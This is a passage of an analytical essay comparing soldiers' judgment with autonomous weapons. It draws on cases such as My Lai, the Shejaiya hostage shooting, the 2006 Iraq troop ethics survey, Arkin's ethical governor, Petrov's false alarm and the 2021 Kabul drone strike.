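The army's inquiry put much of the blame on this kind of failure. Commanders knew that there were hostages in Shejaiya and had prevented strikes on places that might contain them, but the soldiers had "insufficient awareness" that hostages might walk up to them. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the shooting should not have happened. He said the soldiers should have confirmed who the men were before firing, because they held a white flag and were not moving in a threatening way. He added that pressure and the surroundings had made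 this difficult, and that nobody had acted with malice. A preliminary report had already concluded that the soldiers broke their rules for opening fire, according to OPB's *Israel’s military says hostages waved a white flag before being killed* (2023). Halevi took no action against those involved, at least until the end of the war.

An army that investigates itself has reasons to spread responsibility widely, and Hagari said the investigation was only meant to draw lessons. Haim's mother, Iris, thinks the army placed too much responsibility on the soldiers in the field. In October 2026 she published a letter accusing Nitzan Alon, the general who had headed the hostage command, of dismissing soldiers' reports of Hebrew voices. She also said the shooter had acted under orders. Israel National News' *Hostage's mother accuses IDF commander of failing to save her son* (2026) points out that she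 gave no evidence for this and that the inquiry found otherwise.

Combat stress very probably contributed. Hagari spoke of soldiers who had seen friends die and had met gunmen in civilian clothes trying to lead them to bombs. But he also said, in an IDF briefing (2023), that no civilians were moving around the area at the time, and a rested sniper who had been told this might have fired too. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack anyone in the red zone would have shot at all three men. One designed to recognise a white flag and wait might have spared them, but its commanders would have had to choose that setting in a district where they expected Hamas to fake appeals for help.

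### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

Critics of autonomous weapons can point to people who prevented killings, and the best known is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company entered the village of My Lai. Mines and booby traps had been killing and maiming its men for weeks, and a popular sergeant had died two days earlier. The company's captain had told the men to expect an enemy battalion and that the civilians would have left for market. They met almost no resistance but killed several hundred villagers. The US Army counted 347 dead, while the Vietnamese memorial lists 504.

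Thompson was flying low overhead with two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. They saw the bodies of women and children but no enemy. Thompson at first looked for an innocent explanation, such as artillery fire. He dropped smoke to mark wounded civilians so that soldiers would help them, then watched an officer walk up to a wounded woman and shoot her. Later he saw soldiers advancing on about a dozen villagers in a shelter. He landed between them, got out to fetch the villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He persuaded the pilots of two larger helicopters to carry the villagers away. Andreotta pulled a living child out of a ditch full of bodies. When Thompson reported the killings at his base, his superiors ordered the company to stop.

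He risked being shot by his own side, and a court martial if he was wrong. But the situation was plain by then, so he did not need to read faces or guess at intentions. The hard part was believing what he saw and acting on it against other Americans. It helped that he had a wide view of the village, did not belong to the company, and had not shared its losses. His position resembled that of the sailors on the USS Sides.

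Some soldiers on the ground refused as well. Robert Maples would not turn his machine gun on a group of villagers when his lieutenant, William Calley, told him to, and James Dursi would not fire into the ditch. Other men did the shooting, so these refusals saved few people, if any, whereas Thompson saved lives by interfering with the other soldiers.

My Lai therefore doesn't clearly support either side. Thompson stopped part of the massacre, but the soldiers carrying it out were also human, and several of them were acting in grief and anger. Autonomous weapons would not have sought revenge for the dead sergeant. But if the company's commanders had sent such weapons into the village on the same assumption, that everyone left there was an enemy, the weapons would have acted on it, and none would have refused to fire as Maples and Dursi did. Thompson could still have flown overhead, but pointing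 a gun at the weapons would not have deterred them.

### The girl with two goats

Paul Scharre served as an Army Ranger before he worked at the Pentagon. In the spring of 2004, his sniper team hiked all night with 120-pound packs to watch a route near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. At daybreak a farmer noticed them. Then a girl of five or six came out of the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, often looking in their direction. They heard chirping, which they took for her whistling to the goats but later realised was her radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

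In *Army of None*, Scharre says the law allowed his team to kill the girl, since it sets no minimum age for taking part in the fighting and she was reporting their position to the enemy. When the team later discussed what they might have done differently, nobody suggested shooting her. They all knew it would have been wrong. In an interview for Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, he said that a robot that complied perfectly with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

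That goes too far, because the law of war permits an attack on a lawful target but does not require one. A weapon could comply fully with the law and also be programmed never to fire on children. The team also had weaker evidence at the time than in the story, because they had not yet recognised the radio, so the presumption of civilian status might still have protected her. Scharre's example better supports the narrower point that somebody would have to think of that instruction, and every similar one, beforehand, whereas his team did not need a rule.

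Shooting the girl would also have helped the soldiers less than it might seem. The farmer had already seen them, so killing her would not have kept them hidden. A shot would have echoed across the valley, and when the fight with the Taliban began, the gunfire brought all the villagers out of their homes. The crowd looked hostile, and Scharre had to call for a force to get the team out. The soldiers were tired and exposed, but they had time to watch the girl, and she was not about to hurt them herself.

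Other soldiers have also held their fire. A memoir on the veterans' site SOFREP describes a six-year-old in Iraq who brought American soldiers flowers in return for sweets and hugs. She also carried weapons for insurgents, and sometimes took ammunition across the street to them during a firefight. The rules allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them did. The memoir also mentions soldiers who fired at women or teenagers intent on killing them.

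Soldiers' reluctance to shoot children protects only those they recognise as children. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people on a nearby ridge, apparently digging. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, once from close to that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their scarves. The attack killed one girl and wounded four, the youngest aged six. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes the case in a report on human control of autonomous weapons.

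The soldiers in Kunar may have been just as unwilling to kill a child as Scharre's team. But they had no accurate idea of who was in front of them, and relied instead on a strong expectation formed during a week of daily attacks. Scharre's team could see the girl clearly as she circled them.

Soldiers can also realise partway through an attack that their targets may be civilians. In February 2010, American helicopters fired missiles and rockets at three vehicles in Uruzgan province because other crews had wrongly reported that the people in them were fighters. The helicopter pilots then saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear. They stopped firing and radioed that there might be civilians. By then there were 23 civilian casualties, and there would probably have been more if the pilots had not reconsidered.

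### Marshall's riflemen

A reluctance to kill could be a much more important safeguard if it were common among soldiers, not just found in people like Thompson. S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, appeared to have shown that it was common. According to American Heritage magazine's summary of *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in any action, and often as few as 15 per cent, fired at the enemy. He attributed this partly to a "fear of aggression" that civilisation gives a normal person. He later reported that the army had changed its training in response and that the share who fired had reached 55 per cent in the Korean War, according to the history site HNN.

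Marshall said that his figures came from interviews with soldiers soon after combat, but it is doubtful whether he counted anything, so they are best treated as one man's impression. The historian Roger Spiller wrote in 1988 that he had found no statistical compilations in Marshall's surviving notebooks. An assistant who had sat in on many of the interviews could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Harold Leinbaugh, who commanded a rifle company in the Second World War, called the claim "absurd, ridiculous and totally nonsensical." Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, notes that the numbers have been controversial since Marshall published them.

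The roboticist Noel Sharkey accepts that the percentages may be wrong but thinks that the general finding has support from other battles. Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, draws on books by Richard Holmes and David Grossman:

- French soldiers at Wissembourg in 1870 fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them, or about one for every 119 rounds.
- British soldiers whom Zulu warriors had surrounded hit only once in thirteen rounds at point-blank range.
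- Of 27,574 muskets that people collected from the battlefield at Gettysburg, 90 per cent were still loaded. One contained 23 charges.

All of this could have happened without any reluctance to kill. Frightened people shoot badly, as the police experiments showed. A musket takes much longer to load than to fire, so a man who fell or fled would often leave a loaded one behind. Someone who rammed in 23 charges may have been pretending to fight, or may not have noticed in the noise that his musket was failing to go off. Sharkey also mentions a British lieutenant in the First World War who walked along his trench hitting men with his sword to stop them firing into the air. The men may have wanted to spare the Germans, or may have fired high because they were keeping their heads below the top of the trench.

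Even if Marshall was right, the people who benefited were mostly enemy soldiers, whom the law allows riflemen to shoot. A man who never fires cannot kill a civilian, but he is not distinguishing civilians from fighters. If training really raised the share who fired to 55 per cent within a few years, armies can remove much of the reluctance when they want to. Head's rested infantrymen often fired when they should have held their fire, which suggests that modern soldiers are not too slow to shoot, at least on a range.

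### Fear as a limit on killing

Antonio Salinas, an American officer who led soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq, argues in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (2024) that fear, fatigue, stress and hesitation limit how much killing an army can do. His defence of these weaknesses does not rely on conscience. Soldiers freeze for seconds or minutes, sometimes for a whole fight. Attacks stall when men begin to fall, and units stop to evacuate the wounded. Defenders usually surrender or withdraw long before they lose the means to resist. Autonomous weapons would drive past the burning machines beside them and continue until their programming stopped them.

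Salinas extends the argument to governments. A state that risks only machines may go to war more readily and stay in it longer, because no families will demand their soldiers back. A dictator would not have to worry about troops hesitating to fire on a crowd. This last point concerns refusal more than exhaustion. It is probably Salinas's strongest, because a machine would carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one.

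His main argument can be true even though it seems to contradict the experiments in which fear made police officers shoot more people who were surrendering. Fear may raise the chance of a wrongful shot in each encounter while also making soldiers go forward less often, so that they have fewer encounters. At the error rates in the Dutch air-cannon experiment, frightened shooters would wrongly shoot fewer people overall only if fear cut the number of encounters by more than a third (1 − 11.8/18.3 ≈ 0.36), and nobody has measured whether it does.

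Salinas describes a limit on killing in general, which does not necessarily reduce wrongful killing. A stalled attack may mean fewer deaths that day but a longer battle in a city full of people. Fear can also increase deaths by causing an army to run. Sharkey reports that Clausewitz and the French officer Ardant du Picq believed the vast majority of deaths in battle came when the victors chased a retreating enemy. That pattern belongs mainly to older wars, but it is a reason not to assume that panic saves lives.

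An army could also build some limits into machines, such as a fixed area of operation, a time after which they shut down, or a requirement to accept surrender. Commanders could remove those limits when they became inconvenient, but they cannot order their soldiers not to be tired. In this respect human frailty is a more dependable restraint than a software setting, although it restrains soldiers who are defending civilians as much as those who are attacking them.

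### Why incidents cannot yield a rate

Both sides in the argument over autonomous weapons can cite many true stories. These stories don't show how reliable soldiers are, because they don't establish how many harmless people soldiers wrongly shot or how many they met and spared.

Soldiers who hold their fire usually leave nothing to investigate, so their restraint often goes unrecorded. If a sniper in Shejaiya had looked at three shirtless men, waited ten seconds and lowered his rifle, he might have told only a friend. The public knows about the girl with the goats because Scharre later described her in a book about autonomous weapons, and about the girl with the flowers because of a memoir. Even Thompson's rescue was first recorded falsely. The army soon gave him a medal for saving a child from "intense crossfire", though there had been no battle, and took thirty years to honour what he had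 actually done.

Mistaken shootings leave bodies and sometimes relatives who ask questions, so they are more likely to come to light than decisions to hold fire, but many don't. The first official reports from My Lai described 128 dead enemy fighters, and newspapers did not report the killings for twenty months. In Gaza, the soldiers checked the identities of the men they had shot only after noticing that Haim looked Western. If all three had been Palestinians who strayed into the red zone, the unit might well have counted them as fighters. The army told journalists that it does not usually investigate such events during combat, but had made an exception because other hostages were still in danger.

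Investigators often reach other cases late. i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Israeli army's fact-finding body had reviewed about 150 "exceptional" incidents from the whole war. That month the army admitted that its troops had fired on a car carrying a five-year-old girl in 2024 and ordered a criminal investigation. AFP's *Israel army admits firing on car in death of five-year-old Hind Rajab* (2026) notes that her death had drawn international outrage, but few deaths attract that much attention.

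Two units can therefore have the same record even though their conduct differs greatly. Suppose one unit meets 200 harmless people and wrongly shoots 20 of them, an error rate of 10 per cent, while another meets 2,000 and also shoots 20, a rate of 1 per cent. If investigators learn of half the shootings in each unit, and one veteran from each writes about a time he held his fire, both records will contain ten mistaken shootings and one act of restraint.

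Large collections of incidents have the same gap. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, which helped correct a common belief that nearly all of those casualties were bystanders to attacks on real targets. But the finding covers only known casualties and does not show how often soldiers who saw a civilian mistook him for a fighter. It also does not separate frightened soldiers from calm ones.

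CNA used its cases to find out where errors began, a purpose that suits them better. From 2009, planners for the international force in Afghanistan placed snipers before an operation to reduce the need for heavy weapons. They also studied normal daily life in the area, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Over time, the force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent increase in its own. In Shejaiya, the equivalent would have been to tell the sniper's battalion about the signs on the wall.

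CNA also recommended comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake. The data would be uneven at first, because engineers could have a machine log every person it detected and did not attack, but no army keeps such a log for its riflemen. An anonymous survey, like the one the US Army carried out in Iraq in 2006, can at least reach soldiers whose conduct was never investigated.

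## The 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq and Ronald Arkin's argument from it

In 2006 General George Casey, who commanded the American-led force in Iraq, asked for an assessment of his troops' ethics, according to the military paper *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*. The office of the Army Surgeon General already sent a team to Iraq every year to study soldiers' mental health. The fourth of these Mental Health Advisory Teams added questions about how troops treated Iraqi civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, later used the answers to argue that machines could fight more humanely than people.

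The Army's summary, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. They answered an anonymous questionnaire between August and October, and the team also held focus groups. More than three-quarters had been in situations where they could have been killed or badly hurt, and nearly two-thirds knew someone who had been. Over 650 described an event on that tour that had caused them "intense fear, helplessness or horror". One was a medic whose team had pulled two men out of a blown-up Bradley while three were still inside. These experiences were far more severe than the plastic balls or electric shocks used in experiments.

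### What soldiers and Marines reported

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to get important information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
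| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |

These answers are opinions and predictions. The questions about reporting offered five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so the 45 per cent of soldiers who "did not agree" that they would report a killing include those who were undecided. The troops may also have held their views on torture before they went to Iraq. In October 2005, 46 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information was often or sometimes justified. Pew worded its question differently, but the similar result is a reason not to treat the soldiers' answers as a measure of combat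 stress.

About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed said they had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a noncombatant, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as soldiers with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Arkin, quoting the survey's findings, adds that losing a team member in particular was associated with more violations, but he gives no figure.

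The published figures are not quite consistent. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, by the Army doctors Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), gives worse results for the same 1,320 soldiers. In this version, 44 per cent were willing to report a killing, not 55, and 173 soldiers (13 per cent) admitted to needless damage. Those 173 make up 9.8 per cent of the whole sample, without counting any Marines or the soldiers who admitted only to hitting somebody. The overall figure of 10 per cent is therefore probably too low, and none of these percentages is very reliable to the last digit.

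Gale Pollock, then acting Surgeon General, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts about noncombatants had not acted on them. She could not have learned that from the questionnaire, because many respondents admitted to mistreating civilians and the conduct questions that Warner and colleagues reproduce do not cover torture.

The questions also do not cover whether the soldier had killed a civilian. The listed act closest to a wrongful shooting is a kick, and because the wording includes "when it was not necessary," each soldier had to decide whether his own kick counted.

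### Arkin's argument

The argument that Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, builds on these findings has four premises:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Normal human beings do not reliably obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, even after training.
3. Engineers can build a machine without the weaknesses that cause many of these failures.
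4. The machine need not be perfect. If it breaks the rules less often than soldiers would in comparable circumstances, fewer civilians die.

Arkin concludes that armies should pursue such machines vigorously, although he says he hopes nobody will ever need them. He is convinced they can do better than soldiers, but says it is "too early to tell" whether his own attempt to build one will succeed.

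Arkin supports the second premise with evidence from other wars. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in murdering noncombatants. The increase with combat exposure is striking, but counting witnesses and killers together inflates it, because many men can witness the same murder. Arkin also uses S. L. A. Marshall's doubtful figures on riflemen who never fired, which don't belong in an argument about misconduct because holding fire doesn't violate the laws of war.

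Arkin gives six reasons for the third premise. A robot can hold its fire in uncertain situations because it does not need to protect itself. It can carry better sensors than human eyes. It need not feel fear, anger or frustration. It need not fall into the "scenario fulfillment" that the Navy's specialists suspected aboard the Vincennes. It can combine more information more quickly. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also monitor and report their behavior.

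The first of these is the best supported. Dutch police officers shot more surrendering suspects when an air cannon was firing at the officers' legs, and a machine would not fear being hit. The points about sensors and speed are forecasts about engineering. The point about scenario fulfillment is only partly right. A computer does not become attached to the idea that an aircraft is an F-14, but it can still misidentify one without any emotion, as the Patriot's software did when it classified a British Tornado as a missile.

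The last reason fits the survey better than Arkin seems to notice. Many troops would not commit to reporting a comrade who killed a civilian, and a robot that records everything would fill that gap. But the robot would not have to be armed, let alone choose its own targets, and a camera could do the same job.

The logic of the fourth premise is sound, and critics who demand a flawless machine have not answered it. But "less often" has to cover honest mistakes as well as killings out of rage or panic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers in some campaign wrongly kill 100 people, 20 out of rage or panic and 80 because they honestly took a civilian for a fighter. A machine without rage or panic that recognised civilians as well as the soldiers did would save the first 20 lives. If it mistook civilians for fighters 25 per cent more often, it would kill 80 × 1.25 = 100 people, as many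 as the soldiers did. So even a perfectly calm machine has to come close to human performance at recognition, and the survey contains nothing about how well either soldiers or machines recognise civilians.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's answer to the engineering problem is software he calls an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it stores the law of war and the rules for the mission as prohibitions and obligations. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and the mission requires it. The governor then compares the available weapons and firing positions to find the combination that would do the least harm to civilians and protected buildings, and it blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for the value of the target.

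Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in computer simulations in 2009. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and did not fire, because cemeteries were protected places.

That is the right decision under the rules, but the simulation had already supplied who the people were and where they were standing, which a soldier has to work out for himself. It showed that software can apply a rule to a scene that somebody has labelled. In the scene with the toy guns, the labelling is the whole difficulty. Arkin acknowledges this, listing "superior target discrimination" among the daunting problems that remain, along with turning treaties into something a machine can reason with in real time and making clear who is responsible for what it does.

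Arkin also wanted the machine to adapt after a breach, and his laboratory had worked on an "ethical adaptor" modelled on moral emotions such as guilt. He would leave out anger but imitate guilt, which puts him closer to Joanna Wilson's defence of emotion than the usual summary of his position suggests.

### How much anger explains

To support his premise about human failure, Arkin needs a failure rate that a designer could try to beat, and the survey does not provide one. About nine in ten respondents reported no mistreatment during deployments that had lasted nine months on average. The survey counts a Marine who kicked one man in nine months the same as one who kicked somebody every week. Only 13 or 14 per cent of respondents said they had been directly responsible for the death of an enemy fighter, so most had probably never made the decision that an autonomous weapon would take over.

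It is still plausible that troops who needlessly beat civilians also kill some of them unlawfully, and that anger contributes to both. Veterans have described to army psychiatrists an intense and sometimes uncontrollable rage after losing a close team member. But the survey's link between anger and mistreatment has other possible explanations. Soldiers who spend their days outside the base see more fighting, lose more friends and meet more civilians. They would have more to be angry about and more opportunity to mistreat someone, even if anger didn't cause the mistreatment. Or some soldiers may have been hostile before they deployed, and that hostility may make them both angry and violent.

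Suppose, even so, that anger caused the whole difference. If half the soldiers were very angry and misbehaved twice as often as the rest, an overall rate of 10 per cent would mean 13.3 per cent for the angry half and 6.7 per cent for the others. Calming the angry half would cut the overall rate by a third, to 6.7 per cent. If only a quarter of the soldiers were very angry, calming them would cut it by a fifth. These figures may understate the benefit of using a machine, which has less anger than even the calmest soldier. But on these assumptions, most of the mistreatment came from something other than high anger.

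Later research has tried to separate the influences. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, estimated how far misconduct rises, in standard deviations, when each factor rises by one standard deviation:

| Factor | Associated rise in unethical conduct |
|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.30 |
| Witnessing war atrocities | 0.14 |
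| Fighting | 0.13 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.04 |

Aggression is the strongest factor here, but the relation is moderate and close to circular, since aggressive people can be expected to do aggressive things. Witnessing atrocities is a more interesting factor. It may harden soldiers, or it may only identify those who serve in units where atrocities happen, in which case the problem lies more with the unit than with the soldier's state of mind.

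Warner and colleagues found much the same about PTSD in a single brigade in 2008. Soldiers with the disorder had about four times the odds of having mistreated civilians, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat experience, depression and other factors. In the adjusted analysis, each additional combat experience raised the odds by about 7 per cent, so ten more would roughly double them. Depression nearly tripled the odds, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. The analysis rests on only 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment, eight of them with PTSD, and it did not include anger. If PTSD leads to mistreatment by making some people aggressive, a model that adjusts for aggression will show little effect of PTSD even when the disorder is the underlying cause.

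These results are a bigger problem for the view that a few damaged individuals cause misconduct than for Arkin's argument, which requires only that heavy combat makes ordinary soldiers behave worse. The evidence for that claim is about as strong as self-reports can be.

### Orders and the people who give them

In spring 2007 an American first sergeant named Hatley and other soldiers he had influenced killed four unarmed detainees near Baghdad. In a thesis for the US Army's staff college, Furner treats the killings as a leader's decision. The other men did not each have to lose their temper to take part, because someone they were used to obeying had decided to kill the detainees.

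Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes revenge for heavy losses, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing, which are problems with soldiers that robots would not have. It also includes unclear orders, a poorly defined enemy and pressure from above for a high body count, which are problems with the army. If robots replaced the soldiers, the same commanders would still define the targets, perhaps just as vaguely and under the same pressure. A weapon can carry out a commander's orders without sharing his hatred, even if, as Arkin writes, genocidal or vengeful thinking is alien to artificial intelligence.

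A governor with honestly written rules would have stopped a robot from shooting Hatley's detainees, and a robot that kept a record might have deterred him. The safeguard depends on having someone other than the person who wants the killing done write the rules and control changes to them.

The survey results point to failures of leadership. More than a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* names poor training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct. Human Rights First, an American campaigning group, blamed senior civilian leaders, above all the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, for the troops' views on torture, because they had told commanders to "take the gloves off" after the attacks of September 2001. The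 Army's field manual, however, prohibited physical contact during questioning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, so soldiers were getting conflicting messages that had nothing to do with combat stress.

### Training as the alternative

Noel Sharkey replies to Arkin that if soldiers treat civilians badly, armies should train and supervise them better before considering letting a machine decide when to use lethal force.

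An American division in Iraq tried this. The next yearly survey, in 2007, had shown no improvement, so the division's commander ordered a training programme of 60 to 90 minutes for everyone under him. Soldiers had told the survey team that they learned little from slide presentations and would rather hear from their own leaders, so each leader taught the people directly below him, who then taught theirs, down to small groups of soldiers who fought together. The groups watched short clips from war films, including the village scenes in *Platoon* and a moment in *Black Hawk Down* when a soldier must decide whether a child is an enemy. They then discussed what their leader expected and situations they had met themselves, following a script so that every group covered the same points.

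Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500. The first, of 397 soldiers, had answered the 2007 survey three to four months into a fifteen-month deployment. The training took place between December 2007 and January 2008. About three months later, the researchers invited 500 soldiers to fill in a similar anonymous form, and the 421 who did made up the second sample.

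| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
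| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

These are large changes for about an hour of film clips and conversation, and all but one are too large to be explained by chance. The exception is hitting and kicking, where the numbers were small (24 soldiers before, 14 after). There was also no clear change in how many soldiers said their unit bent or ignored its rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force.

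The study's design is a bigger worry than chance. The researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison, and because the forms were anonymous, they could not follow individual soldiers. Everyone in the second sample had also recently heard the right answers from his own officers. Warner and colleagues think this made little difference, since three months had passed and nobody could trace the forms. Anonymity makes it safer to admit misconduct, but a soldier may still give the answer he now knows is correct, particularly when asked what he *would* do. It is harder to explain in this way why fewer soldiers reported seeing a comrade mistreat someone, which is perhaps the most encouraging result.

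The amount of fighting may also have changed. Warner and colleagues regard the two samples as comparable in combat exposure, with the second somewhat higher. But the questions about combat referred to the deployment, and the second group had been in Iraq about three times as long, yet 51 per cent of them had come under attack or ambush, compared with 50 per cent of the first group. If these figures are running totals, the brigade may have seen much less fighting in the months after the training, with fewer occasions for rage. The totals are only weak evidence of this, because the soldiers most exposed to ambushes would mostly have met their first one early. However, in the wider 2007 survey, troops who had been in Iraq longer generally behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade, so this brigade improved against the usual trend.

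The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the training did some good, but doesn't establish how much or for how long. That weakens Arkin's second premise as he stated it. He wrote that it was unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war "even when trained", but many of the leaders of the troops in his main source had not made even the basic rule clear. A fair test would compare the machine with soldiers who have had decent training and supervision. After the course, 5 per cent of troops still admitted needless damage and more than a third still would not commit themselves to reporting a killing, so a machine would have room to do better, but less than the 2006 figures suggest.

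Sharkey's reply is limited too, because the brigade's course dealt with things people do knowingly, such as smashing furniture, hitting a prisoner or keeping quiet about a friend. Soldiers can stop doing those when a sergeant they respect tells them to. Mistakes such as shooting at the first glimpse of a surrendering man are harder to prevent. Three weeks of practice did not close the gap between calm and frightened Dutch police officers, and Kevin Jon Heller argues more generally that training cannot remove the biases behind such mistakes.

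## Decisions made away from danger: Petrov, the Kabul drone strike and the Minab school

If training can't stop frightened people from shooting too soon, an army could leave the decision with a human but move him away from the danger, to a bunker, a headquarters or a trailer in Nevada. Someone who favours this arrangement can accept nearly all the findings of the police experiments and still oppose autonomous weapons. Whether the arrangement works depends on how much bad judgement comes from danger and how much from the other pressures of war.

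### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers used new satellites to detect American missile launches by the heat of the rocket engines. A siren sounded, and the screen showed a missile coming from the United States. Four more followed within minutes, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was easier to believe because relations with Washington were at their worst in years, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

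A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leaders would have wanted most of that time to decide whether to fire back, so Petrov had only a few minutes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov later said he telephoned them and reported a false alarm.

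Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He had learned to expect a first strike of hundreds of missiles, since five would achieve little except to provoke retaliation. He was an engineer who had worked on the system's operating instructions, and he thought the army had put it into service before it was ready. Radar operators on the ground saw nothing, though that was weaker evidence, because missiles so far away would still have been below their horizon. He put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

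Petrov's best clue was probably the number of missiles. To use invented figures, if the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm from the new satellites was one in 1,000, a warning would leave the odds of a real attack at one to ten. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, the odds fall to one to 1,000. The computer could count the apparent missiles, but it could not judge whether anyone would start a nuclear war with so few.

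Petrov was afraid, and later said he had felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan. If the missiles were real, he might be dead within the hour. But reporting an attack would not have protected him, because the Soviet Union could not have stopped the missiles. His fear therefore gave him no reason to prefer one answer over the other, unlike the fear felt by the Dutch police officers who faced the air cannon. He also had not been marching or fighting for days, and he could telephone other people and ask what they saw.

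The case is good evidence that a human under severe time pressure can catch a machine's mistake, but it gives little indication of how often one would. Petrov thought that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have passed the warning on. If he was right, the safeguard that night depended on who was on duty. Nobody knows whether a warning from him would have led to war, since his superiors would still have had to believe it and act on it.

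### Eight hours above a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, while American forces were evacuating people from Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of the airport. Intelligence reports led commanders to expect another attack within days, and some mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, the Americans noticed a white Corolla at a house they linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. They followed it by drone for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food charity. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

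| What the Americans saw | How they understood it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at a suspect house | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | An errand at the home of Ahmadi's boss |
| One man handed another a black bag | A bomb like the one at the airport gate | A computer bag |
| Men loaded heavy containers with care | Explosives | Water that Ahmadi was taking home |
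| A second blast followed the missile | Proof of a bomb in the car | A propane or fuel tank |

Charity workers don't drive to work in any distinctive way, so Ahmadi did nothing that day that would have shown a drone's operators he was harmless. That made the strength of the starting expectation decisive. An analyst who treats each of the first three signs as twice as likely to come from a bomber as from an innocent driver will multiply the odds of a bomber by eight. But if an ordinary working day in Kabul produces such signs just as often, they shouldn't change the odds at all, and an analyst who keeps counting them as evidence will grow more confident during a longer watch without becoming more accurate.

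Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and presented his conclusions that November. He called it an honest mistake and found no breach of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. The drone's video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but Said stressed that a viewer would notice the child only by looking for one. He recommended that strike teams adopt a procedure for challenging their own assumptions and improve their checks for civilians. Nobody was disciplined. Said had not been part of the operation, but he was a senior officer judging his own service, and the full review remained classified.

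Said's published findings describe people who watched a video and interpreted what they saw. They don't support the claim in Mackiewicz (2026), *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, that automated analysis of the car's movements was to blame for the strike.

Nobody was shooting at those people, and the drone's crew had no need to protect itself. But they believed a bomb was about to kill more of their colleagues at the airport, three days after the last one had killed 13, so they felt some of the grief and urgency of combat. They thought they had hours, whereas a planned strike would have allowed days of watching the house. Distance gave them a steady picture and enough time to argue about it, but none of them had the job of arguing that Ahmadi was innocent.

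### The school in Minab

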